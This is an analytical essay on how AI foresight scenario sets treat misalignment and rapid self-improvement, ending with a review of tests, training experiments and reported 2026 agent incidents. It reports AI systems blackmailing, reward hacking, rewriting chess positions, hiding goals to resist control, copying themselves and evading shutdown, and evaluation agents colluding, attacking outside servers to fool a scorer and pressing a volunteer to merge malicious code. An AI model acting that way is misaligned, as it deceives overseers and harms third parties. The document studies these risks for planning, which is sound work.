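# Unintended AI behaviour and rapid self-improvement as inputs to foresight scenarios

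## Scenario planning and the two AI assumptions

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can forecast the relevant conditions. Planners write several internally consistent accounts of how the world might develop, called scenarios, and check how a plan would fare in each. The scenarios are meant to test plans, not to predict the future. Shell took up the method in the early 1970s, and governments now apply it to subjects as different as net-zero policy and artificial intelligence (AI).

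The most demanding AI scenarios rely heavily on the assumptions that AI systems act in ways nobody intended and that AI speeds up its own development. Within a scenario, each assumption is a planning input, which the authors treat as true for the length of the exercise without arguing for it.

### How a scenario differs from a forecast

Most forecasting models project past trends forward. A forecaster can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get a high, a medium and a low result, but the model's account of how the system works stays fixed. The UK's Government Office for Science warns in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that this makes such models less reliable over longer periods.

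Pierre Wack (1985) argues in *Scenarios*, an article on his years as a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, that forecasts are right often enough for people to trust them but fail at the big turns, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters put US growth for 1982 at 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Forecasts that give a range can also fail. Wack reproduces one respected oil company's 1978 range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

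A scenario exercise starts from the plan. The Government Office for Science once ran a workshop for the Environment Agency and the environment ministry on monitoring the environment with networked sensors, and tested the options against four scenarios of wireless technology in 2030. In this kind of workshop, each group assumes one scenario is true and judges whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. Nobody may change the scenario to save a favourite policy. For example, a hypothetical plan to read river gauges over commercial mobile networks might work in a future with cheap universal coverage but need a backup in one where operators stop serving rural areas. The agency would then go ahead with whatever works in all four futures, revise what works in none, and keep the rest as contingency plans.

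Scenario planning with the two AI assumptions is a stress test. Its attraction is that it needs no probabilities, but this is also its main limit. It shows where a plan fails but not how likely that failure is, so planners cannot use it alone to decide how much money to spend on prevention.

### From Kahn to Shell to government

The research institute SRI notes in *Scenario planning* that the method is widely attributed to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation. Kahn became known for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* recounts how the book applied game theory to nuclear strategy and urged readers to think about what they would rather not. He left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, whose biography of him, *Herman Kahn*, credits him with developing the scenario method. Kahn also made outright predictions, with mixed results. The historian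 of science William Ashworth finds that Kahn's 1967 book on the year 2000 was right about the rise of Japan and South Korea but wrong to predict great advances in long-range weather forecasting.

Shell moved the method away from prediction. Since 1965 the company had run a planning system that covered the next six years and, in effect, assumed more of the same. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, tried Kahn's approach on two open questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios were no use, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top managers still could not use it.

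Wack's team rescued the exercise by looking for outcomes that past events had already determined. Wack compares this to knowing that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone predict that something extraordinary will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. To find similar outcomes in the oil market, the team studied each exporting country's reserves and its ability to spend oil revenue productively. No country had plenty of both. Those with the most oil had little use for more money, so they had good reason to limit production just as demand was outrunning supply. A sharp price rise was therefore close to certain, although its timing and size were uncertain.

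In 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios, one with a supply disruption in 1975 and one in which supply stayed sufficient. The second family's "three-miracles" scenario required large oil finds in every province at once, exporters willing to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident in a world without spare capacity. This showed managers who had assumed business as usual what their assumption depended on. Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. The 1973 version, which preceded that October's oil embargo, made the disruption the base case and stated what it meant for each part of the business.

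The case for scenario planning rests on a good argument and a famous example, with little measurement behind either. Wack was describing his own work, there is no equivalent company that planned without scenarios to compare Shell with, and he says the embargo itself convinced the remaining doubters. The magazine strategy+business observes that most companies that write scenarios, including Shell, struggle to turn them into decisions. The Government Office for Science concedes that it is hard to credit a better decision to a futures exercise after the event. The Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future, which makes counting correct predictions the wrong test.

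Governments have since written guidance on scenario planning. An Australian public-service guide (APS Reform, 2024) covers much the same tools as the British toolkit. *Net zero society* (Government Office for Science, 2024) describes four pathways to net zero that are used to test UK climate policy. Departments across the British government have also stress-tested policies against a set of AI scenarios, which officials developed in 2023 and rewrote in *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026).

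### The planner's vocabulary

Planners usually begin by listing the forces that could change their field and sorting them by importance and certainty. A very important force is a critical uncertainty if its outcome is unknown, and a predetermined element if its outcome is already settled, like the flood that follows heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Planners should act on predetermined elements now and build scenarios out of critical uncertainties. They turn a critical uncertainty into a planning input by fixing its value for a particular story. For example, the
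 question "How fast will AI improve?" could become the planning input "AI research runs three times faster by 2030."

A wild card is an unlikely event with a high impact. The Government Office for Science advises planners to cover wild cards alongside likelier possibilities. Planners can treat rapid self-improvement as a wild card, with a contingency plan separate from the main scenarios, or as a critical uncertainty that shapes the whole set of scenarios.

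Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Evidence can narrow it well before anyone agrees on a number. Shell's planners, for example, nearly settled an apparently open question about oil supply by studying the producers. The Government Office for Science therefore goes too far in saying that, unlike risk, this kind of uncertainty cannot be reduced by more data or calculation. Because evidence can help, planners also choose warning signs in advance, which are observable facts that show which scenario the world is moving towards.

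With more than two critical uncertainties, a simple grid no longer works, and planners turn to morphological analysis. They list the values each uncertainty can take, combine them all, and discard the inconsistent combinations. For the British AI scenarios, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations; 13 passed the coherence check, and experts voted for the final five. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, giving 512 combinations. It then excluded every future in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy without AI having first automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as so urgent. That causal claim may be right, but it limited the possible scenarios before any were written, and readers of a finished scenario rarely see such decisions.

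Backcasting works in the opposite direction from a stress test. Planners start from a future they prefer, work back to the present, and mark which of the necessary events they control fully, partly or not at all.

### Unintended behaviour

Unintended behaviour is anything an AI system does that its developers and operators did not intend. The term covers cases that have little in common, and a scenario can shift from a mild case to a serious one without the reader noticing.

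Plain error is at the mild end of unintended AI behaviour. For example, a phone assistant asked to set an alarm for 7 p.m. might set it for 7 a.m. The system has the right objective but fails to achieve it. More capable systems usually make fewer such mistakes.

Greater capability can make an AI system's behaviour worse when its objective is badly specified. Suppose a company wants its automated telephone agent to solve callers' problems but scores it on how quickly calls end. The agent might learn to cut off callers with difficult problems, which would improve its score. A more capable agent would find more ways to shorten calls without solving the problems.

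A system can also learn a wrong goal from a correct objective. For example, a household robot might be trained to load dirty dishes into the dishwasher, in kitchens where the dirty dishes always stand beside the sink. Its trainers reward exactly what they want, but the robot may learn to load whatever stands beside the sink, because that rule earns the same reward in every training kitchen. The error would go unnoticed until someone left another object there, such as a camera, and the robot loaded it. Good test results are weak reassurance here, since the two rules produce different behaviour only in conditions that the tests left out.

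"Goal" in this context is shorthand for what a system reliably brings about across different circumstances. It implies nothing about desires or awareness.

Misalignment is the narrower term, covering only unintended behaviour that arises because a system pursues goals its operators did not intend. The telephone agent and the robot are examples, but the alarm is not. Loss of control refers to a situation, rather than a behaviour, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, so a misaligned system that its operators can still switch off does not qualify.

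Planning documents do not always separate unintended AI behaviour from deliberate misuse. In the British set of scenarios, a single uncertainty called "security" covers whether AI will stay controllable, whether it will act as intended, and how well malicious people will exploit it. A policy that works well against criminals may do nothing to prevent an AI system from acting in unintended ways.

### Rapid self-improvement

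The idea that AI could speed up its own development predates most AI research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

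Good (1962) had outlined the route three years earlier. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then pay many times more for one at the level of a baby, and a little more for a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good opens his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He adds that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Both assumptions of today's AI scenarios, rapid self-improvement and unintended behaviour, are already in the paper, and the danger of the first depends on the second.

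Good's argument establishes less than its conclusion suggests. A machine that surpasses people at everything would by definition surpass them at designing machines, but the definition doesn't fix how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore recast the question as one of growth rates, asking how much further ability a system gains by reinvesting the ability it has. Good's argument is compatible with both slowing and accelerating progress. If each round of redesign yields half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, and progress eventually stalls. If each round yields more than the last and takes no longer, progress accelerates.

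Scenario authors also mean different things by AI doing AI research. In the weakest sense, AI assists a researcher, who chooses the question, has a system write code or search the literature, and checks the results. People's attention still limits how fast the research goes.

Automation is a larger step, in which AI systems carry out the research themselves, from the idea through the experiment to the analysis, while people may still set priorities, supply the computing power and decide what to release. The Centre for Future Generations defines "Automated AI R&D" as agents able to speed up the entire research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them. Because this definition is based on speed rather than on who does the work, very good assistants could in principle meet it. Planners also need to know how close systems have come to automation. A common measure is the time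 horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it.

In the strongest sense, the loop accelerates without further human effort, because each generation of systems builds a better one that does the next round of research faster. The think tank's list of possible drivers includes an extreme version, a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. An organisation could automate all of its research and still see no such acceleration if experiments stay slow, chips stay scarce or each improvement is harder to find than the last.

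A planner may freely assume any of these things for an exercise, but the value of the assumption depends on three questions. How do scenario authors use the two inputs, and does the evidence support the strength they give them? How do these inputs differ from a threat model, which traces a stated causal path from a system or an adversary to a particular harm so that engineers can choose defences? Should scenarios that rest on these inputs guide what researchers work on now?

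## How published scenario sets use the two assumptions

Published scenario sets differ in whether they use both assumptions and whether they vary one without the other. British officials use both. A team at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) varies the speed of progress but leaves out misalignment. The Centre for Future Generations includes both but uses a rule to link them.

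### The British set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warns that officials may have missed evidence because they wrote the first edition quickly, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its five uncertainties are how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate. The team cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 by comparing every outcome with every other. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. These criteria don't measure likelihood, so a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is likely.

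For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science says it used the same method, but it reports no new count of combinations and no new vote. It moved job losses out of "Adoption" to make a sixth uncertainty, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations. Four of the five new scenarios are adapted from old ones, with changed scores. The office tested the results through workshops and outside reviewers, but readers cannot see which other combinations it considered.

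A score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a score of 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. The stories leave out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against them.

Neither AI assumption has its own score. Self-improvement is one of eight topics under "Capability", which also include computing power, data and robotics. "Security" covers alignment (whether systems pursue what their operators intend), control (whether people can monitor and stop them), interpretability (whether people can understand their reasoning) and malicious use.

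| Scenario | Capability | Security | Self-improvement by 2030 | Unintended behaviour by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | AI speeds up AI research but does not fully automate it | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | As in Slow Burn | Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | AI automates much of AI research, with diminishing returns | Systems generally act as intended |
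| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | As in Augmented Growth | Systems generally act as intended |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | Automated research sets off rapid, repeated improvement | The leading system hides goals of resisting control |

Take-Off uses strong versions of both assumptions. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks, because automated AI research adds to the gains from larger models and better algorithms. During training, the most advanced system has acquired goals of resisting human control without its operators noticing. The United States is in an arms race with China, so the people in charge dismiss safety concerns and give the system control over critical infrastructure. Humans still sign off on its recommendations but struggle to understand them. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident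 looks isolated and each fix appears to work.

The Open Frontier scenario includes severe misbehaviour but no take-off. Progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts chip supplies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are almost as capable as the best private ones, but they are hard to monitor and users can easily remove their safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control of a system through misalignment, sabotage or a failure that spreads from one agent to another. Some of these systems have coordinated vast numbers of copies of themselves, gathered resources and evaded shutdown.

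In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, agents automate a large share of AI research and complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, but progress continues at its earlier pace because computing power and good data are scarce. These two scenarios separate the automation of research from the acceleration people often expect to follow. The British set has no scenario in which capability reaches 5 without self-improvement, such as through human breakthroughs, so a planner cannot use it to distinguish the effects of self-improvement from those of very capable AI.

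In the British set, the security score is highest in Augmented Growth, in the middle of the capability scale, where dangerous incidents have pushed developers and governments into serious work on safety. It is lower in both slow scenarios, where investors have cut back and safety research has suffered. The set always pairs more capable AI with less security only at the top of the capability scale.

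### What a single Security score hides

Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 for security, but for nearly opposite reasons that the scores don't show. In Slow Burn, AI systems still act unexpectedly and attackers can hijack them, but defenders generally keep pace. In Transformation Economy, systems generally do what their operators intend, and the serious incidents come from people who misuse them. A department worried about its own AI agents would find Slow Burn the harder test, while a fraud squad would find Transformation Economy harder.

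Take-Off has a similar problem. The scoring guide defines a 1 as a world where malfunctions and malicious use are both severe and widespread. In the story, the leading systems resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, and the US government controls who may use the systems. Terrorists could still do great harm if they obtained the underlying technology, but Take-Off's low score comes mainly from misalignment. Open Frontier scores a 2 mainly because states and criminals launch frequent cyberattacks. Its developers have made progress on getting systems to act as intended, and rogue systems are only an occasional problem.

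The categories also changed between editions. In the summary of the first edition, "Safety" covered whether developers could build reliable systems that behave in line with society's values, and the question about misuse came under the level of use. The Government Office for Science presents the change from "Safety" to "Security" as a clearer title, but Security also includes malicious use. The Office's annex compares old Safety scores with new Security scores as if they measured the same thing.

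The office separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. By the same reasoning, it should split this category into what AI systems do against their operators' wishes and what people deliberately do with them. The office could keep the set's five stories and would need to add only one score to each.

### The OECD set: speed without misalignment

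*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In Progress Slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, it completes many month-long professional projects on a computer. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities, on the assumption that each doubling of the length of task AI can complete comes 10% faster than the last.

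In each scenario, AI is scored on nine scales of ability, such as language, problem solving and vision, where a 5 is roughly human level. In Progress Accelerates, it scores 5 on seven scales and 4 on the two for physical manipulation and robotics. Each scenario also has two variants with a different mix of abilities. In one variant of Progress Continues, for example, AI reasons well but cannot durably learn anything new.

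Like the British office, the OECD team gives no probabilities. The experts it consulted mostly expected performance in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The two variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence (here, human-level performance on all nine scales) and superintelligence. The team calls both "speculative" but concludes that ability levels matching every scenario and variant are plausible, so the label is not a good reason for planners to ignore them.

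Self-improvement plays a small part in this set. Hobbs and colleagues list AI's help with software engineering as one possible cause of acceleration, along with larger training runs and new algorithms. Even the superintelligence variant could come about through breakthroughs by human researchers. Planners can therefore use the set to test a plan against fast progress, but not to find out whether the plan depends on AI improving itself.

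None of the four scenarios or eight variants includes misalignment. The unintended behaviour in them is plain error: systems invent facts, fail in unfamiliar conditions or lose track of long tasks. The authors asked nine technical experts eight questions about what AI would be able to do and how much human involvement it would need, but none about whether it would do what its operators wanted.

Because of this omission, the two sets relate capability to risk in opposite ways. In the OECD scenarios, errors become rarer as AI improves, so the fastest future is also the most reliable, while the fastest future in the British set is the most dangerous. The sets are compatible because they describe different kinds of unintended behaviour. Errors are exceptionally rare in Take-Off too, but its leading system is dangerous because it competently pursues the wrong goals.

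In Progress Accelerates, AI systems work towards broad strategic goals that they can revise when circumstances change. The description does not cover whether the revised goals would still match what their operators wanted. A ministry could reasonably use the scenario to plan for education or jobs, which depend heavily on what AI can do. Using it alone to decide how much authority to give AI systems would be a mistake, because it relies on an unstated assumption that they will behave well.

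Unlike the British set, the OECD set includes a scenario in which AI stays at about its 2025 level. The slowest British scenarios correspond roughly to the OECD's Progress Slows. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, while the British authors used evidence from several months later, when a complete stall may have seemed less likely to them. A plan that relies on AI to save money still needs to be tested against a scenario in which the expected improvement does not happen.

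### A rule that removes a whole group of futures

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape AI and kept nine as yes-or-no questions. Two of these are whether AI can automate AI research and whether anyone has a scalable alignment method, meaning one that robustly gives AI its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the AI's work accurately.

The centre chose these nine to be as causally independent as possible, but it then tied alignment to automated research by discarding every future with neither automated research nor scalable alignment. It reasoned that AI is less likely to become highly capable and agentic without automated research, which makes alignment a less critical concern.

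The effect of this rule is easy to calculate. The 512 possible combinations include 128 for each of the four pairings of automated research and scalable alignment. The rule deletes all 128 combinations that have neither. The centre's ban on arms races without automated research removes half of the 128 that have alignment but no automated research, leaving 64. Its other two published exclusions concern different questions and reduce every remaining group by the same proportion, to 21 in every 32. This leaves:

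- 84 combinations with automated research and no scalable alignment
- 84 with both
- 42 with scalable alignment and no automated research
- none with neither

Taken literally, the surviving combinations include slower AI research only where somebody has solved alignment. This is odd, because slower research would hardly guarantee a solution. The centre probably meant that whether alignment is solved matters less in such futures. But a planner who works only from these combinations will never consider a future in which AI research is slower and alignment remains unsolved.

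The idea that faster self-improvement leads to worse behaviour also affected the choice of questions. The centre considered including a "discontinuous take-off", its most extreme form of self-improvement, but left it out of the nine questions because it thought the main effect would be to make misalignment more likely.

The centre says openly that it chose some futures for their usefulness. It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that these were not unlikely but mattered less to policymakers. This is a fair way to keep a set short, but readers may assume that the omitted futures are impossible.

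### The grid of combinations

A grid of the three sets shows which combinations they neglect. Here, self-improvement is fast if AI's work on AI research accelerates progress. Unintended behaviour is severe if systems pursue wrong goals or escape control and cause serious harm, and mild if people can contain the errors.

| Self-improvement | Unintended behaviour | British scenarios | OECD scenarios | Centre's surviving combinations |
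|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Mild | Slow Burn, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues | 42 |
| Slow | Severe | Open Frontier | None | None |
| Fast | Mild | None | Progress Accelerates | 84 |
| Fast | Severe | Take-Off | None | 84 |

The placements are approximate. The OECD scenarios count as mild only because they leave out misalignment, and Progress Accelerates is in a fast row although AI's own research is only part of the cause. The centre asks whether a scalable alignment method exists, but systems could behave tolerably without one. Augmented Growth might also move to a fast row under the centre's definition of automated research if its agents make research three times faster, but the British scenario set gives no multiplier.

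Only one scenario, Open Frontier, combines severe misbehaviour with no take-off, and it depends on special conditions: open-weight models are everywhere, countries barely cooperate and attackers generally outpace defenders. A reader could conclude that slow progress is dangerous only when anyone can download a powerful model. None of the three sets includes a scenario in which progress is slow and a few companies keep their models private but still lose control of them.

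The British office and the Centre for Future Generations disagree about whether this combination is consistent. Open Frontier's systems need regular human help and do poorly at open-ended tasks, yet rogue ones evade shutdown and build up resources. That looks inconsistent if escaping control takes broad, human-level ability, but much less so if it takes mainly technical skill, because the same systems outperform experts at cybersecurity and can run weeks-long cyber campaigns. AI abilities are very uneven, so a system could be good at breaking into computers long before it was good at research. The combination is therefore worth including in any scenario set.

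The table overstates how well published scenarios cover take-off with well-behaved systems. The only finished scenario of this kind is Progress Accelerates, whose authors never considered that the systems might misbehave. The first British edition came close to this combination with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In that scenario, highly capable systems are quickly becoming part of the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In 2026 the Government Office for Science merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had scored 5 and 1, to create Take-Off. The merger removed the set's only pairing of top capability with good safety.

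The office said it merged the two old scenarios because they overlapped, both covered misalignment, and the change made room for Augmented Growth, a more hopeful future with a medium level of capability. But the old scenarios had differed by three points on safety, and planners needed that difference to separate the effects of capability from those of misbehaviour.

### Why authors link the two

The main argument for linking the assumptions is that researchers can study a system's failures properly only once the system exists, so if new generations arrive faster, there is less time to study each one before it is replaced. The Government Office for Science says safety measures tend to lag behind capability and may fall further behind as capability improves faster. It also cites an estimate that investment in AI capability may be more than 100 times investment in alignment research.

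A race makes this worse. A developer with a rival close behind has a lot to lose from delay, so it has a reason to test less and release sooner. Governments face the same pressure when they believe that a small lead could decide a war. In Take-Off, nobody acts on the warnings because of this pressure.

Very capable systems are also harder to check. People can usually recognise a wrong answer in a field they know well, but may be unable to judge a plan no human could have written. A misaligned system could exploit this by behaving well whenever it expected a test.

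These arguments show that fast self-improvement makes misalignment more likely, but not that the two must occur together. The argument from lag assumes that automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. That may be true, because AI learns best from tasks whose results a computer can check, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a system is hiding its goals. But if AI could do much of the safety work, the gap between the two kinds of research might stay the same or narrow.

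The argument from races assumes that the leading developer has a close rival. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a developer with a large lead could spend more time on alignment, and that governments could intervene more easily. The missing scenario could plausibly start with a developer that is at least a year ahead and devotes much of its automated research to safety.

The reverse inference, that slow progress brings safety, is even weaker. Slow progress gives researchers more time, but it can also take away their funding, as it does in both slow British scenarios. It also doesn't stop careless operators from skipping existing safeguards. The British office warns that malicious use could grow even if capability improves slowly.

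Agreement among scenario authors adds little support for the two assumptions, because the authors draw on each other's work. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of the outside experts the British office thanks for advice or review. The OECD team interviewed a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the British set. Take-Off and Progress Accelerates share a sentence about what robots can do. The Centre for Future Generations used the first British edition to support its choice of method and met regularly with other scenario writers to discuss drafts.

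In its glossary, the British office says that the uncertainties behind a set of scenarios should be independent of each other, yet its annex links lower capability to higher security and higher capability to lower security. Such links help authors write believable scenarios, but they do harm when authors use them to decide which scenarios to leave out. If fast self-improvement makes misalignment more likely, planners should include a scenario with both, but they still need the other combinations to find out which assumption makes a plan fail.

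### The cost of empty cells

Suppose a regulator plans to test every new AI model for three months before hospitals may use it. In Take-Off, this plan fails for two separate reasons: developers replace models before the regulator has finished testing them, and the models behave well during the tests while hiding their real goals.

More staff and automated tests would help the regulator keep up with new releases, but they would do little about deception, because a larger team running the same tests would get the same misleading results. To guard against deception, the regulator would need to monitor models after approval, limit what they could do and make sure that hospitals could work without them.

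A regulator that stress-tests its plan only against Take-Off cannot tell how much each remedy helps. It could learn how much of the plan fails because of speed alone from a scenario with fast progress and well-behaved systems, and how much fails because of deception from one with slow progress and deceptive systems. The second result might be more useful, because it would show that some precautions are worth taking whether or not AI research accelerates.

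Empty cells also affect when planners act. An agency that has seen severe misbehaviour only in take-off scenarios may wait for signs of a take-off before it prepares for a loss of control, and so be unprepared if a moderately capable system causes the trouble. Where take-off always comes with misalignment, planners may wrongly assume that solving alignment would remove the danger. Take-Off also includes mass unemployment, an arms race and a great concentration of power in a partnership between the US government and leading companies. Better-behaved AI might ease the arms race a little, but it could make the job losses worse, since employers give more work to systems they trust.

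Few departments have time to test a plan against ten futures, let alone 32, so five detailed stories may get more use than a complete grid. But planners can fill a cell without writing another full scenario. They can change part of an existing one, as the OECD variants do in about half a page. The Government Office for Science also recommends testing plans against sudden shocks, such as the discovery that safety checks agreed by governments and leading developers do not work. A department could add this shock to Augmented Growth, in which systems behave well. It could also run Take-Off again without the hidden goals.

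### How the health department narrowed the set

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it treated high AI capability as a given. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the question was how the health and care system would use and govern it. It therefore left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Staff extended the three remaining scenarios further into the future and examined the effects on patients, the workforce and equity. They revised the scenarios after interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

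Leaving out the slow British scenarios was sensible for some purposes. A health service takes years to train staff and replace its computer systems, so it has good reason to study futures that would strain both. Even the slow scenarios have AI that is much better than in 2026, so none of those left out was a future in which AI stands still.

But the choice removed the only scenario with severe misbehaviour and no take-off. The remaining three score 3, 3 and 5 for capability and 5, 4 and 1 for security, so AI in this set is either fairly capable and well behaved or extremely capable and deceptive. The department also redefined security as whether governance can manage risk without making the UK less competitive, which draws attention further from what the systems themselves might do.

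The missing case could easily arise in a hospital. A scheduling agent of modest ability might learn to meet its waiting-time target by cancelling the appointments of hard-to-place patients. It could do serious harm without a hidden plan or any help from automated AI research. Open Frontier would have led the department to ask how staff would notice such a fault, who could switch the agent off, and how the hospital would book patients the next morning.

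## From observed unintended behaviour to a planning assumption

The hospital scheduling agent that cancels appointments to meet its target is an invented example. A health department would want some reason to think real systems behave this way before using the example as a planning input. Staff would have to notice the cancellations and find out whether the target or an ordinary software fault caused them. They would then count how often the target was the cause and judge whether next year's more capable agent, which would also control the operating theatres, would do the same.

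Evidence about AI is turned into a planning assumption in four steps: observation, diagnosis, estimation and projection. The evidence comes from constructed tests, experiments on training, and incidents involving real systems. It is much harder to tell what caused an incident than to explain the result of a constructed test, where researchers control the conditions but the situation is artificial.

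### Tests and training experiments

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a well-known constructed test as part of a study of what it called agentic misalignment. A model played an assistant at a fictional company and had an objective. It came across an email revealing an employee's affair with a colleague and blackmailed the employee. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, note that Anthropic conceded in its supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A blackmail rate from such a test measures how often a model takes the only route left open, which may differ greatly from how often it would look for such a route.

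In another test that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers had models play chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. The researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible hacking, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Tests like this are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how they would behave at work.

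Training experiments can show where such behaviour comes from. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, as the telephone agent did by cutting off difficult callers. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) linked reward hacking to wider misalignment. A model that learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the cheating.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces this effect in a simple, open-source training environment. Averaged over four or five training runs per condition, its results show that reward hacking increased misalignment when no countermeasures were taken. Training the model on tasks that were hard to cheat on helped, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn to break rules in general. The paper also tested training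 the model on artificial documents to give it a belief meant to stop the misalignment from spreading. The model's behaviour in tests suggested that it had taken up the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned.

These experiments offer the best evidence about causes because researchers can compare models that differ mainly in whether they learned to cheat. But researchers measure the resulting misalignment with constructed tests, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often it would cause harm outside the laboratory.

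### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

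OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Flaws in the benchmark made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 eventually used an improvised message board. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk.

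About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, while OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or services.

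The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several false identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

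### What observers miss

An incident enters the evidence only if somebody notices it and makes it public. AISI caught its own incident through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to find or disclose two incidents it rated critical. The four incidents dated from June, and OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one critical incident, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked its request.

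Organisations whose systems are accessed may see even less. In October, India's computer emergency team said that agents from AI developers had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations. None of those organisations had detected the access, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. They learned of it because the developers reviewed their own records and told the Indian government.

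Developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI's agents took over a German coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, but the company did not disclose the event because it considered it similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. Axios, which Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI*, reported in September that leading developers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be trivial, but a planner cannot treat the public cases as a random sample. Because deception attracts attention, it could be more common in the catalogue than in the full record.

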